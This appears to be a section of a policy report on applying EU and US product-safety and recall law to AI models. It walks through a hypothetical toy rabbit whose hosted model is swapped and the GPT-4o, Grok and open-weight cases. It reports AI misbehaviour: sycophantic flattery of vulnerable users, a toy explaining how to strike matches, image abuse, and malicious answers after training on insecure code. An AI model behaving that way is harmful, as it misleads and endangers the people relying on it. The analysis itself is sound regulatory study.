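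Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty has been in force since 11 September 2026. That duty also covers products already on the market, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to the technology consultancy Star, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and then a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

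The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the Commission interprets as being reasonably certain after an initial assessment. The EU's new reporting platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), so a company has to be able to show from its own records when it became aware.

The Act has its own concept of substantial modification. A security fix that only reduces risk does not normally count, nor does a new language or icon. A feature that changes the product's purpose may count, and so may an update that creates cybersecurity risks the manufacturer had not assessed. The Commission's July 2026 guidance also treats a substantially modified version as a new placement on the market, but not a further download of the same version.

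The Act does little about a model's bad advice. It requires a manufacturer to report that a hacker has taken over a talking toy, but not that the toy has started explaining how to light matches because its model changed, since that involves no attack. Under the guidance, the Act also normally doesn't cover software that users access remotely without installing it, which probably excludes a chatbot in a web browser.

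### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles have found ways to approve a process for making changes instead of judging each change from scratch.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must ask the FDA for a new clearance before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". This is a burden for companies that often retrain their AI software. In December 2022 Congress let companies include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

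For example, a company whose software looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of cases in a set of images never used for training, and to perform no worse than the old version for any age group. The company would not release a version that failed. To have the software look for lung cancer too, the company would probably need to submit a new application to the regulator.

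UN Regulation 156 takes a similar approach to road vehicles. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it in June 2020, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates. Before each release, it must assess whether the update affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes or steering. If so, it may need their approval again. It must also record which software each vehicle runs, tell the owner what an update does, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car with its old software or in a safe state. Software relevant to approval can carry an identification number that inspectors can read from the vehicle.

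The United States does not use Regulation 156, and the regulation probably would not have prevented Waymo's failure with school buses. Under it, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters, and Waymo did not foresee how its new prediction method would interact with an older feature. The records would have helped afterwards by showing investigators at once which cars had the August release.

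Like drug-style approval, both systems suit a general-purpose chatbot less well, because no plan could list every kind of answer that retraining might change.

### A toy with a hosted model

Suppose a toy maker in Utrecht starts selling a talking rabbit in January 2027. The rabbit sends a child's words to a model that an American company runs on its own servers. The toy maker tests the rabbit thoroughly, and it refuses to discuss matches. In June the American company replaces the model with a cheaper one under the same name and tells nobody. The rabbit now explains how to strike a match if a child asks twice, much as Kumma did in the PIRG tests. In September a five-year-old follows the explanation and is badly burned.

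The toy maker is the rabbit's manufacturer because it sells the rabbit under its own name. The American company did not become the manufacturer by changing the model. The GPSR's Article 13 does not apply to toys, and under the 2009 toy directive only an importer or distributor can become a manufacturer by modifying a toy, and the American company is neither.

It's doubtful that anyone has substantially modified the rabbit. The risk has clearly increased and the rabbit's performance has arguably changed, but the Blue Guide's test also requires that the product be supplied again, and nobody has done that with the existing rabbits. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act was similar. According to a summary in Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026), a major change by an outside cloud provider is not by itself a substantial modification of the product if the service is not under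 the manufacturer's responsibility, though the manufacturer still has to manage the resulting risks.

The case is different for rabbits the toy maker sells after June, because each unit must be safe when it reaches the market. The toy maker is now selling rabbits it has never tested with the new model, perhaps without knowing it.

If the child's parents sue, the toy maker cannot avoid liability by proving that the rabbit was safe in January. The hosted model is what the directive calls a "related service", a digital service without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. Because the toy maker agreed to the supply of the model, the model falls within the toy maker's control. If the toy maker's contract let the supplier change the model, the toy maker has only a weak argument that it agreed to the old version alone. Parents also should not lose their claim because of a contract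 they have never seen.

The parents can also sue the American company as the maker of a defective component. The company's best defence would be that the defect came from the rabbit's design or from the toy maker's instructions, for example if the toy maker had told the model to play a daring explorer who never says no. If both companies are liable and the toy maker pays the parents in full, it can try to recover money from the American company.

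The toy maker must report the burn to the authorities, because the GPSR's rules on accidents apply to toys too. The American company has no such duty under the GPSR. It might have to report to the EU's AI Office if its model is classified as having systemic risk under the AI Act and the burn counts as a serious incident. The toy maker's report could easily omit the June change to the model, since only the American company knows about it.

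The power to repair the rabbit is also split between the toy maker and the American company that supplies the model. The toy maker can switch off conversation, add a filter or connect the rabbit to another company's model, as FoloToy did with Kumma. Only the supplier can correct its new model or bring back the old one. An authority can order the toy maker to act, but toy law gives the authority no clear power over the supplier.

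EU law therefore gives the family someone to sue, but it does not require the supplier to tell the toy maker about the change. The toy maker could require notice in its contract, though a small firm in Utrecht has little bargaining power against a large AI company. A law requiring suppliers to notify business customers before replacing a model would fix this at modest cost.

### A toy with a fine-tuned model

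Now suppose the toy maker downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on children's stories and runs it on its own servers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can weaken a model's safeguards even if the examples are harmless, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. The rabbit's explanation of matches might therefore be an unintended result of fine-tuning on harmless stories.

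Responsibility in this case is much more concentrated in one company, the toy maker. It is the manufacturer, and it made the change. It can test each version of the model before using it and restore an earlier one in minutes, and nobody can replace the model without the company's knowledge. It must also report any accident.

If a separate firm fine-tunes the model and sells the result to the toy maker, that firm is liable as the maker of a component. It probably won't take on the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to talk like a rabbit takes a tiny fraction of that.

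The original developer has a good defence if its model refused to discuss matches before the fine-tuning, because the defect arose later and the developer cannot send updates to copies on other people's servers. The directive's exclusion for non-commercial open-source software may also protect the developer.

The parents' lawyer has one argument against a commercial developer. The directive's definition of control includes modifications that a manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open license lets anyone modify the model, so the developer would control every fine-tuned version, including those it had never heard of. A court would probably reject this, because the recitals justify continuing liability by the manufacturer's ability to exercise control after launch. Lawmakers seem more likely to have meant consent to a particular partner's changes. But if the original model already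 explained matches to anyone who asked twice, the defect may have existed from the start, in which case the developer cannot blame the fine-tuning for it.

### Can an assessment keep up?

A common objection to applying product law to AI is that a one-off assessment cannot fit a system that adapts continuously. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes more narrowly that high-risk AI agents (systems that plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as email or a web browser) cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if they have "untraceable behavioral drift." It adds that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on how to treat changes in behavior while a system is running.

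Defenders of product law can reply that much of this drift is the developer's choice. A language model's weights normally stay the same while people talk to it and change when the developer installs new ones, so the developer can freeze a version, record which version gave each answer, and retest before the next replacement. The AI Act already allows for planned changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn. These changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified and assessed them in advance.

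Retesting also takes less work than it sounds, because it only has to show whether the new version is worse. Suppose the old rabbit explained matches in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations about fire, and the new one does so in 1 of every 100. About 1,100 simulated conversations with each version would have roughly an 80% chance of revealing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Utrecht toy maker could run this test every night and discover the silent replacement by morning. To detect a smaller change, such as a doubling of the old rate, it would need about 23,500 conversations with each version.

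The reply works well for the fine-tuned rabbit. For the hosted one, it depends on the supplier. Some AI companies sell access to fixed versions of their models but eventually retire those versions, and the toy maker must then move to a new one whether or not it has finished testing. Staying on an old version forever is also risky, because the toy maker can be liable for missing updates.

An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay frozen. If the rabbit remembers what a child has told it, two rabbits with the same model will behave differently after six months. An agent that searches the web will find pages that did not exist when its maker tested it. The toy maker can deal with some of this by limiting the rabbit's memory, saving copies of that memory, and running tests with simulated months of conversation. That would require strong privacy protections, since the memory contains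 things a child said in confidence. If the maker cannot reconstruct what the rabbit remembered when it gave a dangerous answer, this is the untraceable drift that *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes, and the maker should not sell a rabbit with that kind of memory.

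## What would it mean to recall an AI model?

Suppose Katrin's health app runs on a hosted model, and a German authority concludes that the model gives dangerous advice about medicines. If the product were a kettle, the authority could order a recall, and owners would return it for a repair or refund. Katrin has nothing to return, and the same model may also run in thousands of other companies' products.

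### What the laws call a recall

The European Union's GPSR defines a recall most narrowly, as "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have. Read literally, its definitions of recall and withdrawal don't cover a developer changing a hosted chatbot or switching it off. The developer would still have to act, because the GPSR requires manufacturers of dangerous products to take whatever corrective measures are necessary. But consumers have a right to a remedy only if there is a recall, so a developer that called its correction something else might not owe its users a remedy.

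The GPSR also gives some support to a looser reading of "recall". It lets consumers repair a recalled product themselves if they can do so easily and safely, and it lists "software updates" among the things a company may have to supply for the repair. Lawmakers evidently thought a recall could include an owner updating a heater at home without returning it to anyone.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also defined a recall as a return. The final definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, adds "taking out of service or disabling the use of an AI system". Switching off a chatbot fits that wording well, but the definition covers systems made available to "deployers", and someone who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer. Switching off a chatbot for a teenager at home might therefore not count as a recall, although doing so for a law firm would. A court would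 probably disregard this distinction, since the same system often serves both kinds of user.

American law depends less on the word "recall". The CPSC can order a repair, a replacement or a refund, and a corrected model could count as a repair. The agency chooses the remedy, whereas the GPSR normally gives the consumer a choice. The larger obstacle in the United States is the dispute over whether a chatbot is a consumer product.

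### Who could order one

Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks the rules. They set a deadline of at most 15 working days, according to the text of Article 79 on Springlex (2024), a website that reprints EU laws. Providers of high-risk systems must act without waiting for an order. They can withdraw, deactivate or recall the system, according to DATUREX's *Art. 20 AI Act*, and must also inform the businesses that use it. These duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

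The European Commission has a separate power to request that the developer of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to its *Article 93* page. It can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can evaluate the model with help from independent experts and access to source code, according to its *Article 92* page. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

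The AI Act defines recall for a *system* but not for a *model*. A system is what people use, such as an app with its screen, filters and instructions, and the model is one component of it. Recalling a model would presumably affect every product that contains it, including the Utrecht toy maker's rabbit. Article 93 does not specify who would tell the toy maker or how long the company would have to find a substitute.

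The Commission has had its full enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. As of early December, it did not appear to have used those powers to restrict, withdraw or recall any of them. Authorities that have forced chatbots offline have relied on other laws. In 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority objected to how the service handled personal data and to its lack of an age check.

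### The parts of a recall

Stopping supply is the easy part of recalling a hosted model, as long as the developer remembers every route people use to reach it. Besides its own app, the developer usually offers an API, which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. Cloud companies may also resell access. The developer can stop supply selectively, by switching off one feature or closing the service to one age group or country.

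An AI developer can notify users more easily than a heater manufacturer can, because the developer has contact details for most account holders. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify. A written notice must include the headline "Product safety recall", a description of the hazard and an instruction to stop using the product immediately.

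That is enough for a heater, because it can't burn anyone once it is unplugged. A chatbot's advice can stay dangerous after the developer has corrected the model. If the app told Katrin in March that she could take ibuprofen with lithium, she may still be taking both in May, even if the developer fixed the fault in April. A useful notice would therefore explain what the model got wrong and between which dates. The developer could also search its logs for people who had asked about those medicines and warn them. This would mean processing medical conversations again, so an authority should require the search to be automated and the warning to be visible only to the user.

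It is harder to say what remedy a recalled model's users should get. Under the GPSR, the company must offer at least two of three options: repair, replacement, or a refund of at least the price paid. It may offer just one if the others are impossible or would cost disproportionately more. A corrected model would be a repair, and another model could be a replacement if it had "at least the same value and quality".

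The refund is difficult to calculate for a subscription. If ten million people have each paid €20 a month for a year, refunding one month would cost €200 million and refunding the whole year €2.4 billion. The developer would surely argue that the larger sum was disproportionate when it could repair the model for everyone at once. But consumers are always entitled to a refund if the company does not complete the repair within a reasonable time. People who use the chatbot for free would get little from a refund, so the repair is the most important remedy for them.

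Proof that a recall is complete would have to change the most. A chatbot developer reaches a 100% completion rate as soon as its servers switch to the new version, so the rate means even less than it does for a heater. The developer would instead have to show how often the old and new versions gave dangerous answers to the same questions, preferably ones that somebody else had chosen.

Finally, a recall leaves a public record. In the EU, this is an entry on the Safety Gate portal. For an AI model, the entry should identify the version, the dates it was in use, the behavior that led to the recall, and the correction. Companies may be reluctant to create such a record. According to Cooley, the EU's new risk-assessment method lets authorities presume a serious risk just because a company voluntarily recalled the product. The presumption does not apply if the company withdrew the product for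 purely commercial reasons, so a developer has an incentive to describe a safety withdrawal as a routine upgrade.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI came close to recalling a model in April 2025, after it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, and it told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them.

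According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several adjustments, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

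OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable results, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

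OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation.

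| Part of a recall | What OpenAI did | What an authority could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping supply | Replaced the model within about four days | Very little, since no authority would have been faster |
| Notice | Published two explanations on its website | A direct message to people who had used the update, warning them about advice they had received |
| Remedy | Gave everyone the earlier version | Perhaps a refund option for subscribers |
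| Proof | Promised to test for sycophancy before future launches | Test results for both versions, checked by an outsider |
| Public record | Described the causes in detail | An official entry, and a later check on OpenAI's promises |

Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It also asked how OpenAI had informed the people who had received the sycophantic answers. The GPSR already applied in April 2025. If the Commission is right that the GPSR covers chatbots, and the update made ChatGPT dangerous, OpenAI was legally required to notify the authorities and its users.

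The missing test results matter because the older version may have had the same fault in a milder form. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could not easily show how much better the restored version was. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, and if his parents' allegations are correct, GPT-4o was already dangerously agreeable by then. An authority that asked for test results from both versions might have discovered this while OpenAI was still treating the problem as one bad update.

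### Grok

Governments forced Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, offline in January 2026. Users of the social network X had found that it would undress people in photographs if asked. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Malaysia and Indonesia acted first, as Ang (2026) reported in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended Grok on 11 January. The Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia restored access at the start of February, relying on a written commitment from X. An official called the commitment "the basis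 for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to a report carried by APSN (2026), an Asia-Pacific news archive. Indonesia also threatened to suspend Grok again if it found further violations, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*.

Britain investigated without blocking the service. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's announcement of new safeguards but kept the investigation open. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported that X risked a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and a court order blocking the site. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act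 in late January, and in December Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules.

The suspensions in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines show that an authority can stop the supply of a hosted model in its own country within days, although some users will get around a block with a virtual private network. They also show how weak the proof of a repair can be, because the governments let Grok return on X's promises and planned to check afterwards. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the Grok platform. Correcting a model does not delete the images it has already made, so an authority would have to order their removal separately.

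The usual recall notice would also have gone to the wrong people. X could have written to everyone who used Grok's image tool, but many of the people harmed were women and children in the photographs, who may never have used it. Similarly, a notice to Waymo's customers might not have reached the schoolchildren near its cars.

### When users want the product back

Users may object to losing an AI model, whereas most people are glad to be rid of a dangerous heater. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could still have been several hundred thousand people.

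*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used the model in a creative business called its unannounced removal "a huge blow". A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that users also disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements.

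These studies show that withdrawing a model can hurt people, but not how many. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of successive GPT models, mentions a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If users' attachment to a model is part of the danger, their wish to keep it is weak evidence that it is safe.

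Doctors face a similar problem with some antidepressants. Stopping the drug suddenly can harm the patient, so the doctor reduces the dose gradually. An authority could withdraw a model gradually too if the danger builds up slowly. It could require a few weeks' notice, a way for users to save their conversations, and information about where to find help. But if a model is encouraging suicidal users to act on their thoughts, the authority should order the developer to stop that behavior immediately and deal with the other users' distress as well as it can.

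The retirement also shows that a withdrawal can leave other versions of a model available. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February, but developers could still use a frozen version from November 2024. This is acceptable when a company retires a model for commercial reasons. In a safety recall, the authority would need to know whether the older version had the same fault.

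### Side effects of a repair

As with the pharmacy chain's recipe chatbot, changing one of a model's behaviors can alter others. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. Developers making a safety repair would train for good behavior, but they could still make the model worse at something they did not test. An authority should therefore ask for tests of other important behaviors as well as the one that prompted the recall.

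Going back to an older version avoids new side effects but brings back old problems. The older version might lack information about a drug interaction that researchers discovered last year, or be easier to jailbreak. It also might not work with software that other companies have built around its successor.

Those companies make a sudden recall riskier. Suppose an app uses a model to read medicine labels aloud to blind people, and an authority orders the developer to switch off the model because it gives bad advice about suicide. The app never discusses suicide, but its users can no longer use it to check which bottle they are holding. OpenAI gives business customers a limited transition period when their work depends on a retired model, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In a safety recall, an authority could allow a similar period for uses that do not involve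 the dangerous behavior. It would have to check whether each use qualifies, since a company may not know everything its customers ask.

### Graded corrections

These difficulties are good reasons to have other responses to a fault besides switching off the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed graded measures in *Deployment Corrections*. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a capability or forbid a type of use. If those steps were not enough, the developer could shut the model down. They recommended that developers prepare these measures before an emergency and write them into their contracts, so that business customers know their access might change.

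Developers have since used several of these measures. OpenAI's new system prompt on the Sunday night partly corrected the problem and gave the company time to carry out the full rollback. According to Wu, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. xAI restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse them but did not prevent misuse by subscribers.

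Official standards for recalling AI models are still at an early stage. Draft guidance in *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, from the European standards project StandICT.eu, recommends that every organization have a recall policy that states when it will start a recall, who is responsible and how it will communicate. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model but does not specify which measure to use for which danger.

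An authority could begin with the mildest measure that reliably stops the harm. For Katrin's app, that might mean blocking questions about combining medicines until the developer has tested a repair. Users would keep the app's other functions, and pharmacists could answer the blocked questions. Blocking one topic would be less suitable for sycophancy, which can appear in a conversation about any subject, so OpenAI was probably right to replace the whole model.

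### Weights that cannot be called back

O'Brien, Ee and Williams limited their proposal to models whose developers control access, because most of these measures cannot be enforced once people have downloaded the weights. An early example is Galactica, a model for scientists that Meta released in November 2022. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days because the model was inventing convincing but false scientific papers. But the weights remained available, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them.

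Much more now depends on such models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They are mainly worried about China, but removing an American open-weight model from the same products would presumably take just as long.

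The developer of a dangerous open-weight model can still publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask the websites that host the weights to take down the old one. But it usually has no list of the people who downloaded the model, and others may have fine-tuned it and released it under new names. The developer may therefore be unable to calculate how many copies remain uncorrected, whereas a company recalling heaters can subtract the number it has repaired from the number it sold.

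An authority can achieve more by acting through the businesses that use the model. If a health app runs on downloaded weights, the authority can order the app's maker to replace them, and the maker has customers it can notify and money it could lose. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems by requiring businesses to suspend a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Such an order would not reach a private person running the model at home. A developer should therefore test a model more thoroughly before releasing its weights than it would test a model it could switch off later.
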